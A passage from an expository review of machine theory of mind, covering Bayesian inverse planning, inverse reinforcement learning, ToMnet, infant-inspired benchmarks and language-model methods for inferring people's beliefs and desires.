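| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model that left out the effort of walking did badly at inferring beliefs, even though it represented them. If walking takes no effort, a trip around the building shows little about what the student expected to find there.

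The motion cues did almost as well as the full model on beliefs, which weakens the case that people must be reasoning about minds. But the researchers had to fit five separate weights to get that result, and the predictions fell into two clusters with little variation inside them. The figure of 0.91 for desires mostly reflects differences between seven broad kinds of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or turning back from the far one. Within each kind, the model's predictions had almost no relation to people's desire ratings, which varied little.

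In the second experiment, Baker and colleagues asked people about the world instead of the student. They recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 176, because a server error lost the rest. Participants knew the student's order of preference among three food carts, but they couldn't see where the carts were or whether his two favourites were open. They used only his path to judge how likely each of six arrangements was. The full model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, and the simpler models' at between 0.46 and 0.63. Motion cues predicted these answers much less well than they had predicted judgements of belief in the first experiment, even with 48 fitted weights.

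The researchers produced 78 scenarios for the first experiment but left out five because the behaviour in them was inconsistent with a rational agent. This is reasonable when testing how people understand sensible behaviour, but it means the correlations don't cover cases where a person plainly acts against their own interests, which an observer of real people will often see.

Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan quite efficiently when they walk towards food, so observers are right to assume that they do. They also suggest that observers may make the same assumption in areas where people do not plan well. If so, a machine that copied human theory of mind perfectly would also tend to overestimate how rational people's behaviour is.

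### Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning

In a 2019 article in *Current Opinion in Behavioral Sciences*, Jara-Ettinger extended this idea to theory of mind as a whole. He compared our mental model of other people to a reinforcement learning model that we can run forwards to predict actions and backwards to explain them.

Beliefs correspond to the agent's model of the world, and desires to its reward function. The agent combines the two to find a policy that maximises utility, and this policy corresponds to an intention. Carrying out the policy changes the state of the world, and the agent revises its world model in response.

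This is a wider definition of IRL than Ng and Russell's, in which the observer infers only the reward function and assumes the agent knows the environment. The thesis is more convincing for the wider definition, because a method must be able to represent mistaken beliefs to explain why the student walked around the building.

Jara-Ettinger acknowledges that there is "little agreement" on how to match the two sets of concepts. Researchers have interpreted the reward function as a goal, as a desire and as an intention that applies only in one context. The choice matters if a machine will act on the result. The student's last few steps fit a reward for reaching the Korean truck, which is correct as a goal for that day. But a machine that stored this reward as a lasting desire might bring him Korean food every day, even though he only went there because the Mexican truck was missing.

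Jara-Ettinger also describes several ways in which current IRL models fall short of human theory of mind, one of which concerns beliefs. Suppose someone has left wine in a coffee cup, and Sally takes a sip and spits it out. We infer that she didn't know about the wine, without considering whether she knows the speed of sound. But an IRL model can only assess complete descriptions of everything an agent believes. Jara-Ettinger suggests that a more human-like observer would start by assuming that other people's beliefs resemble its own, and then represent only the important differences.

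Desires have structure that a single number for each state doesn't show. A person may want coffee only after eating, or may like coffee and like milk but not want them together. An observer who recorded a number for each combination, without learning the rule behind the numbers, could not predict how much the person would want a new combination. Some models therefore represent desires as combinations of simpler parts and derive a reward function from them in each context.

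His greatest concern is that IRL treats everyone as making decisions the same way. Two people with the same beliefs and desires may reasonably do different things, and people also forget, get impatient and miss solutions that seem obvious afterwards. In the terms used here, their planners differ, so an observer needs a behavioural model of each person as well as an estimate of their reward function.

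Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023) took up the proposal in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, and reviewed existing IRL algorithms to see what they could contribute. They found that most work had focused on rewards and neglected beliefs. An agent can be wrong about where things are, as the student was, or about what its actions will do, like someone who doesn't know that the floor is icy. Researchers had developed methods for both kinds of error, but most IRL algorithms assumed that neither occurred.

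The review also points out that the features in an IRL algorithm are usually the ones the observer perceives. Someone watching a blind pedestrian might explain her route by shop signs and traffic lights, although she is navigating by sound and touch. The resulting reward function could fit her path well even though it is based on things she never notices.

To infer intentions, an algorithm has to allow for people who lack the skill to get what they want and people who pursue different aims at different times. Ruiz-Serra and Harré found methods for each problem, including some that sort a person's behaviour into groups and infer a separate reward function for each group. As of January 2023, they found no method that could handle desires, beliefs and intentions together in large and uncertain environments. They also judged the existing algorithms highly specific to the tasks and environments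 used in training. Most of these algorithms use only observations, whereas people also talk to those they are trying to understand, who are trying to understand them in turn.

Ruiz-Serra and Harré call the ambiguity of rewards the foremost challenge in IRL, but they argue that an observer doesn't need the exact reward function, because the point of knowing it is to act strategically in a particular interaction. That standard is fair for a robot passing a pedestrian in a corridor, but too low for a machine that makes choices on someone's behalf in situations where nobody has watched them choose.

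### Learning what each agent is like

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that deals with one of these problems, which is that some agents pursue their goals more reliably than others. The benchmark tests whether a computer model's predictions about agents match infants' expectations. In each episode, eight short trials show how an agent behaves, followed by a test trial in which it may or may not behave as expected. The model is nearly perfect on most of the tasks.

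It is *hierarchical* because some of its variables describe the agent and stay the same across trials, while others describe a single trial. Its main parts are

$$\theta_n \sim \text{Dirichlet}(1,\dots,1), \qquad \beta_n \sim P(\beta), \qquad g_m \sim \text{Categorical}(\theta_{n_m}),$$

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta_{n_m}\, Q_{g_m}(s,a)\big).$$

Each agent $n$ has a preference distribution $\theta_n$, which gives the probability that it will go for each object. The Dirichlet prior favours no object over another. Each agent also has an efficiency $\beta_n$, which plays the same role as β in the Boltzmann rule. The prior on efficiency slightly favours efficient agents.

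In each trial $m$, the observer sees which agent $n_m$ is present and where it starts. The agent draws a goal $g_m$ from its preference distribution, after the model removes any objects the agent can't reach and rescales the remaining probabilities. The agent forms a policy $\pi_m$ for reaching the goal. The Q-value of an action is minus the total cost of getting to the goal if the agent starts with that action. At each time step, the agent acts, the state changes and the observer receives an observation, which could in principle be noisy.

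The observer starts each trial with what it learned from the previous ones. Suppose an agent can go for a red or a blue object, and its goal is clear in each trial. At first, the observer gives each object a probability of 1/2. If the agent goes for blue in all eight trials, the probability of blue in the test trial is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.9. If a new agent appears, the observer returns to 1/2, because one agent's preferences don't predict another's.

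The model infers the agent's efficiency in a similar way. It considers five values of β between 0.2 and 0.8, and direct paths make the higher values more probable. After eight trials of wandering, the lower values are more probable, so another detour is not surprising. To judge the test trial, the model calculates how far its estimates of the goal and the efficiency shift, and how improbable the agent's movements are. If any of these three measures is large, the trial is implausible.

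However, θ doesn't measure how much the agent wants something, because in this model the agent draws its goal before considering how far away it is. A long walk to the blue object is therefore no stronger evidence of preference than a short one. The puppet that took crackers when both snacks were equally near, and cookies when the cookies were closer, would appear to like them equally. Five-year-olds take the distance into account, and so does the food-truck model, which weighs the value of each truck against the walk.

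### How inverse planning compares with inverse reinforcement learning

The maze model is a special case of Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL. If there are only three candidate reward functions, each giving −1 per step until the agent reaches its goal (A, B or C), their formula gives the probability of each goal. Ruiz-Serra and Harré likewise describe the early work on inverse planning as a subset of IRL.

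| | Bayesian IRL | Maze model | Food-truck model | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the observer infers | A reward function, possibly over all states | A goal, usually from a short list | The value of each truck and the student's beliefs | Each agent's preferences and efficiency, and its goal in each trial |
| The agent's beliefs about the world | Assumed to be true | Assumed to be true | Inferred, and possibly false | Assumed to be true |
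| The reliability β | Set in advance | Fitted to participants' ratings | Fitted to participants' ratings | Inferred for each agent |

Inverse planning usually considers a narrower range of possible desires than IRL does. A reward function for the maze could have a separate number for each of its 153 squares, but an observer that infers the alien's current goal chooses between three marked goals, A, B and C. This avoids most of the ambiguity in IRL, because the researchers have excluded the zero reward and the strange rewards that potential shaping produces, without any evidence against them from the alien's behaviour. If the alien were heading for something unmarked next to A, the observer would still divide all its confidence among A, B and C, and could end up almost certain that the goal was A.

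The food-truck model is broader than textbook IRL because it can infer false beliefs. This makes it more accurate when the agent is mistaken, but it also gives the observer more ways to explain the same behaviour. A student who goes straight to the Korean truck may like Korean food best. Or he may prefer Mexican food but believe the Mexican truck isn't there. His path is the same in both cases, and only a trip around the building would help the observer tell them apart.

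In both approaches, someone has to write the behavioural model by hand. For the food trucks, the researchers had to specify which actions the student can take, the penalty for each, what he can see from each square, how he updates his beliefs and how reliably he plans. In return, the models need little or no training data, and each part has a meaning that people can check. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this manual work the main limitation of their approach, because it grows as environments become more realistic and goals more complex.

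## How neural networks learn to predict agents from their behaviour

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn a behavioural model from examples, instead of someone writing one by hand. They trained their network, ToMnet, on observations of many simulated agents to predict what each would do next. They did not build in the assumptions that agents have goals, that they plan, or that they may see only part of their surroundings.

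The network also had to do this for agents it had never observed before. Its training was therefore a form of *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. Over many encounters, it got better at using a few observations of a new agent to predict the rest of that agent's behaviour. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what it learned about agents in general and correspond to a Bayesian observer's prior. As it observes a particular agent, it forms a temporary summary of that agent, which corresponds to the observer's updated probabilities.

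### The three parts of ToMnet

In each training example, the network receives recordings of one agent's past episodes and, in the harder experiments, the beginning of that agent's current episode.

The *character net* reads the past episodes and summarises what the agent is generally like. It converts each episode $\tau_j$ into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together:

$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_j f_\theta(\tau_j).$$

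Such a list is called an *embedding*. Its numbers have no preset meaning, and the network learns to use them in whatever way improves its predictions.

The *mental state net* takes the current episode so far and the character embedding as input, and produces a second embedding, $e_{\text{mental}}$. An agent's character stays the same across episodes, but its mental state depends on what has happened in the current one, such as whether the agent has already reached the first of two targets.

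The *prediction net* takes both embeddings and the current state $x_t$, and gives a probability for each possible next action:

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid x_t, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}}).$$

It also predicts which object the agent will end up taking and how long the agent will spend on each square, with later visits counting for less.

During training, each prediction the network makes receives a penalty. For a prediction of the agent's next action, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the action the agent took. The penalty is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%. Training adjusts all three nets together to reduce the total penalty, which does not depend on whether the network has inferred the agent's reward function.

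The first experiment used agents without any goals. Each had fixed probabilities of moving in one of four directions or staying put. In one population, most agents did the same thing nearly every time, while in another their behaviour varied much more. If a new agent from the first population moves left once, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 96% that it will move left again, compared with only 25% for an agent from the second. ToMnet learned to approximate the Bayesian answer for whichever population it trained on. Its predictions were worse on the other population, because the prior it had learned was suited to the agents in its training set.

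### Inferring what an agent is after

The next agents pursued rewards on an 11 by 11 grid with randomly placed walls and four objects. Taking any object ended the episode. The researchers drew each agent's reward function at random from a distribution that usually gave nearly all the reward to one object. The penalty was 0.01 for each move and 0.05 for walking into a wall. The agents could see the whole grid and planned perfectly.

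Given one complete episode, ToMnet made predictions for a new grid that resembled what the agent then did. In a harder version of the task, it received between 0 and 10 snapshots, each with a single move from a different past episode. Its predictions improved with the number of snapshots. Even with none, they were better than chance, because all the agents shared some behaviour. For example, the agents moved out of corners, and if walls left only one object within reach, they took it.

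In a third version, a fifth of the agents received a penalty of 0.5 for each move instead of 0.01. Suppose an agent's favourite object is worth 1 to it and the others are worth nothing. With the 0.01 penalty, the agent will cross the whole grid for its favourite, but with the 0.5 penalty, it will go for its favourite only if that object is less than two steps further away than the nearest alternative. An observer who sees the agent take a nearby object therefore can't be sure that the agent likes it.

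ToMnet learned to take this into account. After a long trip, it predicted that the agent would seek the same object again, but after a short trip to the nearest object, it mostly predicted that the agent would again take whatever was close. However, ToMnet had been trained on both kinds of agent, in a world where distance and walls were the only obstacles, so the experiment doesn't show that it could account for a new kind of obstacle.

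### Predicting other neural networks

Perfect planners are easy to describe, and an observer with a hand-written model could also have predicted their behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore turned to neural-network agents that they had trained by reinforcement learning. To get the full reward, these agents had to reach a subgoal and then take their favourite object. Some were blind and knew only their own last action and reward. Others could see the 5 by 5 block of squares around them but had no memory. A third group had both sight and memory.

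The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on another 120. Each set came from 30 separately trained networks, 10 of each species. The researchers made four versions of each network by swapping the objects it saw, so that each version had a different favourite. The test agents were new to ToMnet, but they belonged to the same three species and had learned in the same way.

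The table shows how well ToMnet predicted the test agents' next actions with and without its first two parts. The last column gives the constant probability that would produce the same average penalty.

| Parts of ToMnet in use | Average penalty | Equivalent probability of the true action |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction net only | 1.12 | 33% |
| With the mental state net | 0.98 | 38% |
| With the character net | 0.86 | 42% |
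| With both | 0.73 | 48% |

The penalty for the agents in the training set was almost the same, at 0.72, so the full network had not simply memorised them. Its predictions also depended heavily on having the right agent's character embedding. When the researchers gave it another agent's embedding, the penalty rose to 1.69, slightly higher than the penalty for guessing among the five actions at random.

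ToMnet's predictions also differed sensibly between species, even though its input didn't include species labels. It predicted that blind agents would continue until they hit a wall and then turn, and that agents without memory would take whatever object they came across. It predicted that agents with both sight and memory would explore and look for the subgoal.

### Agents with false beliefs

In a classic test of theory of mind, a child watches Sally leave an object in one place. Someone moves the object while Sally isn't looking, and the child has to say where Sally thinks it is. A child who gives the object's real location has not separated Sally's knowledge from their own.

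The grid version of this test used an agent that had seen the blue object, its favourite, but had to walk away from it to reach the subgoal. When the agent reached the subgoal, the four objects sometimes changed places. If the agent was close enough to see the blue object move, it became much less likely to turn back, but if it was too far away, it turned back as it would have without the swap. ToMnet's input covered the entire grid, including the object's new location, but it still predicted that the distant agent would head for the old one.

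ToMnet's predictions were imperfect. No change outside the agents' field of view affected their next moves, but ToMnet predicted that distant changes would have some influence. More surprisingly, a network whose training had never included objects changing places showed the same pattern, which suggests that it had learned how an agent's actions depend on what the agent has seen.

The network may not represent beliefs, because it only had to predict movements, and a rule such as "agents react to what is within two squares of them" would predict many of them. Rabinowitz and colleagues advised against crediting the result to any special feature of their design, and concluded that this kind of theory of mind can arise just from observing competent agents with limited sight.

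The researchers had to train ToMnet to state agents' beliefs explicitly. They taught the agents to report their beliefs about where each object was, then taught ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour. ToMnet learned, for instance, that agents with a narrower view were wrong more often. However, the agents' reports did not drive their actions. The researchers also doubted that the method would scale in this form, because it needs direct access to other agents' beliefs, and people reveal theirs only sparsely.

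### What researchers could read off the embedding

For the perfect planners, the researchers limited the character embedding to two numbers, so that each agent could be plotted as a point in two dimensions. Agents with the same favourite object ended up close together, so a researcher could easily see what an agent preferred from its position.

But this worked because the researchers already knew the agents' preferences and had coloured each point accordingly. Without the colours, they would have seen four clusters without knowing what distinguished them. They could have examined some agents in each cluster to find out, but they would have needed another way to tell what those agents preferred.

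An embedding of two numbers was no longer enough to predict the neural agents well, and with eight numbers the researchers could find hardly any structure in it. They then added an *information bottleneck*, a penalty on how much information the embedding carries about an agent. With this penalty, two of the eight numbers indicated the species, two others indicated the favourite object, and the remaining four went unused.

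The bottleneck also helped the researchers discover that the agents with sight but no memory fell into two groups. By comparing ToMnet's predictions for the two groups, they found that one explored by keeping to the wall on its right and the other by keeping to the wall on its left. This is good evidence that a predictor can help people find patterns in behaviour that nobody has named in advance. However, this pattern was a habit of movement, and the method does not separate habits from preferences.

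### Why a prediction is not a reward function

ToMnet outputs probabilities of what an agent will do. Those are enough for a robot that only has to keep out of people's way, but a machine that is supposed to help has to plan, and planning requires a score for every outcome it might bring about. Suppose an agent that loses 0.5 of reward per move is five steps from a red object worth 1 to it and one step from a green object worth nothing. Going to the red object would bring it 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and going to the green one would bring −0.5. The agent takes the green object, as a good predictor would expect. If a machine could carry either object to the agent, the red one would be worth more to it, but a machine guided by the prediction would deliver the green one.

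A researcher could learn more by carefully choosing which situations to test the network on. If both objects were one step away, the agent would take the red one, and ToMnet might predict this if the past episodes contained some evidence of it. With enough of these predictions, the researcher could treat them as the agent's behaviour and infer a reward function. But this is inverse reinforcement learning with a predictor in place of the demonstrator, and it has the same ambiguities. The predictor also adds its own errors, especially in situations unlike those it was trained on.

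The machine could instead do what the network predicts the agent would do. But as in the example of the boy and the sweets, copying the agent doesn't help when the machine has options the agent never had.

Like the sighted agents, each blind agent had received a reward for one specific object during training. Because the blind agents couldn't see the objects, their movements did not depend on which object that was. ToMnet's embedding therefore contained no information about their favourites, but this did not make its predictions worse. A machine that had to fetch the right object for a blind agent would need that information, and no observer could have got it from the agent's movements.

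### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet in the same kinds of grid it had trained on. A network can do well on such a test by learning patterns that don't hold elsewhere. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by changing the situation between training and testing, using tasks adapted from experiments on infants.

Each episode shows eight familiarisation videos of a simple shape moving around a grid, followed by two possible endings, one expected and one unexpected. In the preference task, the agent goes to the same one of two objects eight times, which stays in roughly the same place. The two objects then swap places. In the expected ending, the agent goes to its usual object in the new place. In the unexpected ending, it goes to the usual place and takes the other object. The unexpected ending looks more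 like the earlier videos, so an observer that only compares pictures or paths will mistake it for the expected one.

The other tasks ask whether the observer:

- attributes a preference only to the agent that showed it
- understands that an agent may settle for another object when a barrier surrounds its favourite
- expects an agent to take a short path, unless that agent has already been inefficient
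- realises that an agent fetches a key only when a locked barrier stands between it and its goal.

A model passes an episode if it finds the unexpected ending more surprising. Guessing gives 50%.

Gandhi and colleagues provided 28,000 training episodes with simpler versions of the elements in the tests. In one type, for example, the agent chose between two objects right beside it, so a model could learn that agents have consistent preferences but not how they move to a preferred object farther away. To pass the tests, the model had to combine what it learned from different types of episode. The training episodes never included an unexpected ending.

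The researchers tested three neural networks with designs inspired by ToMnet. BC-MLP and BC-RNN predicted the agent's next action, and Video-RNN predicted the next frame of the video. BC-MLP processed each moment of the earlier videos separately, while BC-RNN processed the moments in order. The researchers did not test traditional IRL methods, because those methods require trying out policies in the environment and the benchmark provides only recordings.

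Later researchers tried other designs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues applied their hierarchical Bayesian model, which infers each agent's preferences and efficiency. Hein and Diepold (2022) used a video transformer, a network that can relate any frame to any other. *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) introduced IRENE, which represents each scene as a graph of objects and their spatial relations. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model judged correctly.

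| Task | Hierarchical Bayesian model | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN | Video transformer | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 99.7 | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| Preferences of particular agents | 99.2 | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 |
| Inaccessible goals | 99.7 | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Efficient action | 96.0 | 88.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 77.1 | 94.7 |
| Use of a key | 98.5 | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 |

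The first three networks were good at predicting short paths and bad at predicting preferences. BC-MLP scored well below chance on preferences because it had learned where the agent usually went instead of which object the agent chose. The other two mostly predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, whatever it had chosen before. All three had done well on the training tasks, so their training performance did not reveal these failures.

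The networks did quite well on the tasks with a key, but largely because they expected the agent to head straight for its goal. This is correct when there is no barrier or the barrier is not in the way. When the barrier enclosed the object, their scores fell to between 47% and 63%. IRENE did better than they did there, at 83.5%, but worse on the two easier versions. When Bortoletto and colleagues trained IRENE without the episodes that teach what keys and barriers do, its average on the key tasks rose from 71.5% to 80.4%, because a network that ignores barriers is right in two of the three versions.

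The two later networks had opposite weaknesses. The video transformer usually recognised what an agent preferred, but predicted that a new agent would prefer the same thing. IRENE did much better than the others at telling agents apart, but scored at chance on recognising preferences. A network probably can't link preferences to particular agents without recognising preferences, and one experiment suggests that IRENE may not have been linking them. A version whose graph connected only neighbouring objects scored 98.2% on telling agents apart, although it remained at chance on preferences and assigned less surprise to the longer path in about two-thirds of cases in one efficiency test. A high score on telling agents apart is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned which agent has which preference.

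The Bayesian model's lead is an unfair measure of planning against learning, because the model received the positions of the agent and objects directly instead of having to find them in video. Its developers also built in the rules of the grid, including how keys and locks work, and tuned its plausibility scores on artificial episodes. Bortoletto and colleagues left it out of their comparison for similar reasons. But ready-made positions cannot account for the whole difference, because IRENE received them too and still failed on preferences. The Bayesian model also had a variable for each agent's preferences and a planner to connect them with movement, whereas IRENE had to learn any equivalent from the training episodes.

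These scores date from 2021 to 2023 and come from small, specialised networks. They show how a predictor can succeed in training and still fail to attribute preferences, but they can't be used to judge what today's much larger models can do.

### Comparing the networks with infants

The benchmark takes its correct answers from earlier research on infants, but its designers had not yet shown infants these particular videos. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the videos to infants over Zoom for *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*. In their main experiment, 58 infants aged about 11 months completed at least one of six tasks, and 32 completed all six.

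The infants looked longer, a sign of surprise, when an agent switched to a different object and when a previously efficient agent took a needlessly long path. They showed no clear expectations on the other tasks, where they did not reliably treat a preference as belonging to one agent, take into account that a goal was blocked, or recognise that a key was no longer necessary. Earlier studies with simpler or more familiar displays had found such abilities, so the unfamiliar videos may explain these results. In the task with a newcomer, for instance, the new agent appeared only in the expected ending, and infants may have looked at it just because it was new.

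Stojnić and colleagues then compared the infants with the three networks from the original benchmark. The networks' patterns of surprise differed from the infants' by between 0.297 and 0.492 on a standardised scale. An imaginary observer that was never surprised would have differed by only 0.143, partly because the infants' own reactions were weak on several tasks.

The results also only partly fit the benchmark's name. A model that gets nearly everything right, like the Bayesian one, does better than real infants on about half the tasks. Its score shows that it makes the judgements researchers consider correct, but there is direct evidence for only some of the tasks that babies make those judgements from the same videos. The infants, however, needed only the eight familiarisation videos, while the networks also needed background training.

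### New situations and the cost of a goal

Another benchmark, *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), tests something closer to a reward function. Its 8,400 animated 3D videos show an agent jumping over walls, climbing ramps and crossing gaps to reach objects. The tests cover preferences and efficient paths, as well as two inferences that require the observer to consider how much effort actions take. In one, the agent makes a detour behind a screen, and the observer should infer that the screen hides an obstacle. The other is based on Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which infants judged how much a character wanted each target from the obstacles it was willing to clear.

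The researchers compared two models. BIPaCK is a Bayesian inverse planner with a physics simulator. It infers a reward for each object and a cost for each movement, then checks what an agent with those rewards and costs would do. ToMnet-G is an extended version of ToMnet that predicts the agent's path. Both received the true positions of everything in the scene. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model rated the surprising video as more surprising, first after training on every kind of test and then after training that left some kinds out.

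| | All tests | Cost and reward tests |
|---|---|---|
| Individual human observers | 91 | 87 |
| BIPaCK, trained on everything | 96 | 95 |
| ToMnet-G, trained on everything | 90 | 89 |
| BIPaCK, tested on a type of trial left out of training | 94 | 94 |
| ToMnet-G, tested on a type of trial left out of training | 65 | 48 |

With full training, the neural network was about as accurate as a person. But it fell to chance on costs and rewards, which suggests that it had not learned to infer how much an agent wants each object. A model that had learned this could have applied its inferences to a slightly different arrangement of obstacles. BIPaCK could do so because it represents rewards and costs separately from any particular path.

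The neural network's mistakes also show what it had learned instead. In some of the preference tests, the agent always moved away from the object behind the harder obstacle. The network used this cue, so it did not need information about the agent's earlier preferences. In another test, an agent passed straight through a solid wall. After training without any trials of this type, the network rated this as less surprising than a normal path in 95% of cases.

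BIPaCK's advantage depended on its makers supplying the planner, the simulator and the assumption that goals are objects. Shu and colleagues point out that it also needs an accurate 3D reconstruction of the scene and a model of the physics, which may not be available outside a laboratory. They suggest that training on a wider variety of physical scenes might help neural networks generalise better.

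### Giving a network separate beliefs and desires

Newer work uses larger environments. In *HiVAE* (2026), a network is given the first part of an agent's route and has to predict its destination from 3,185 possibilities, instead of from four objects on a grid. Prediction is harder on a larger map, and the start of a route often fits many destinations. A network that succeeded would still output only a destination.

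Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that a pure predictor can't show what an agent would do with different beliefs or preferences, because it has no separate representation of either. Their network first estimates what a pedestrian likes and which places the pedestrian believes are open. It then predicts the destination using only these estimates and the current route. A researcher can change one of the estimates, such as whether the pedestrian believes a café is open, and see how the prediction changes.

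The network was tested on simulated pedestrians in a world with 24 places to visit, such as classrooms and places to eat. All the places were open, but some pedestrians wrongly believed that certain ones were closed. Halfway along the route, the network predicted the right destination 36.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for a Bayesian planner programmed with the method the pedestrians used to choose their routes. Once the whole route was visible, the planner was right 93.1% of the time and the network only 55.6%, partly because of how the network averages over all the steps of a route.

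The estimates of desire affected predictions as intended. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with those of someone who wanted only one kind of place, the predicted probability of that kind rose by 34 percentage points on average. Changing the estimated beliefs had a less consistent effect. Marking the true destination as closed usually lowered its predicted probability, but did not consistently raise the probability of other places of the same kind. The network also identified mistaken beliefs poorly, scoring 33% on a measure that combines the share of mistaken beliefs it found with the share of its findings that were right. Removing beliefs altogether changed its accuracy in predicting destinations by less than one percentage point.

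Even so, the network can predict what the same agent would do if it wanted something else, which ToMnet has no direct way to do. It still doesn't recover a reward function. Its "desires" are the probabilities that a pedestrian will choose each place. As in the hierarchical Bayesian model, the simulated agents choose a destination without considering how far away it is, so these probabilities don't measure how much they want to go to each place.

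The method also depends on the simulator for its training labels. The researchers programmed every pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, and used them to train the network and check its answers. Recordings of real people have no such labels. Doering and colleagues do not claim that behaviour alone is enough to identify beliefs and desires, and they expect that work with real people will have to check a network's answers against indirect evidence.

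## How language models infer what people want

ToMnet learned about agents only from the way they moved. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, including novels, advice columns and forum posts in which people explain why someone did something. They might explain that a woman crossed the room because she wanted the pear, or that a man left early because he thought the shop closed at five. The model can therefore learn from text that people act on wants and beliefs, instead of having to discover this from thousands of paths. It can also use facts missing from gridworlds, such as that people avoid curry when they have a stomach ache.

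This knowledge can replace some of the work researchers did by hand for inverse planning. An observer needs to know, for example, what else the person could have done. Ordering tea shows a preference for tea over coffee only if the café also had coffee. In standard tests of inverse planning, the researchers usually supply the options. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) instead uses language models to generate them, because the models capture regularities in the situations people describe.

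### Proposing hypotheses for an inverse planner

An observer also needs hypotheses about what the person wants. The maze model considered three goals because its designers had listed three. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, had a language model write the list instead. In their method, LAIP, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) first writes 20 hypotheses about a person's tastes. At each step, GPT-4o reasons about what the person can see and estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis. Ordinary code then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis, given the action the person took.

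They tested LAIP on a variation of the food-truck experiment. A person can eat at a Chinese, a Mexican or a Japanese restaurant, but has to be in certain rooms to see whether a restaurant is open. In the main example, the person walks away from the open Chinese restaurant until the Japanese one comes into view, finds it closed and goes back to eat Chinese food. The best explanation is that the person likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican.

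Each hypothesis started at 5%, and LAIP raised this one to 48.4%. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the probabilities directly, it fell to 1.2%, even though the evidence supported it. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 11.9%. GPT-4o could apparently judge each step but combined the judgements badly. Over ten paths, LAIP's answers with GPT-4o correlated at 0.94 with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. Smaller models tended to gain most from leaving the arithmetic to code.

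LAIP can also allow for circumstances that nobody listed in advance. In another example, Carol wants to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice's birthday and has seen Alice choose food four times. Alice, a character played by another language model, picked Thai food once. The other three times, illness, her location or a limited choice led her to eat something that wasn't among her favourites. The direct prompt gave a 62% probability to hypotheses that Alice likes plain or comfort food, and 5% to two hypotheses that matched her real tastes, Thai and Indian. LAIP gave those two 37%.

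Bayes' rule explains why Alice's choice of plain soup is weaker evidence of her tastes when she is ill. Suppose that, when ill, a lover of Thai food would eat plain soup with probability 0.8, and a lover of plain food with probability 0.9. Seeing Alice eat it while ill then multiplies the odds that she prefers plain food by only 1.125. If the probabilities were 0.1 and 0.7 for people who are well, seeing her eat it while well would multiply the odds by 7.

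LAIP gives Carol probabilities for statements such as "Alice likes Thai food". She can use these to book a table, but they aren't a reward function, because the statements don't measure how much Alice likes anything. Carol couldn't work out from them how long Alice would be willing to drive for a Thai meal. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a language model may propose stereotyped hypotheses. If every hypothesis about Alice came from a stereotype, Carol could only use Bayes' rule to find the stereotype that fitted best.

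Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, went further and let the method decide which mental states to consider. One of their test stories is about a florist, Kavya, who sees some fresh roses. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. Does she believe they are fresh? AutoToM first builds a small model that contains the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes. The story leaves open whether she noticed the damage, so this model gives each answer 50%. AutoToM then scores the model:

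$$U(M,q) = -H\big(P(q \mid X)\big) - \alpha\,|M|.$$

Here $M$ is the model, $q$ is the question, $X$ is what the story reports, $H$ is the entropy of the answer and $|M|$ is the number of mental variables, each of which lowers the score by α. The score is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, which is below the threshold of −0.693, so AutoToM adds Kavya's action and goal. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to arrange damaged roses, so her action is evidence that she thinks they are fresh. If extra variables don't help, AutoToM includes earlier moments of the story.

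Across five benchmarks, AutoToM with GPT-4o averaged 80.9%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. The gain was largest on long records of people looking for things in an apartment, where accuracy rose from 44.0% to 75.5%, and smallest on short stories like Kavya's, where it rose from 82.4% to 86.9%. When people chose the variables, the average was 82.7%, so automating the choice lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points.

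However, a model can score well by being certain even when it is wrong. With two possible answers, Kavya's first model would have passed at about 64% confidence in either answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model sometimes gives inaccurate probabilities when hypotheses are similar, and that AutoToM can miss a relevant mental state. AutoToM outputs a probability for the goal, belief or next action in question, not a reward function.

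### Writing a model of the agent on the fly

LAIP and AutoToM rely on a language model to estimate how likely an action is. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, gave that job to a planner. In their system, LIRAS, the language model only writes what the planner needs:

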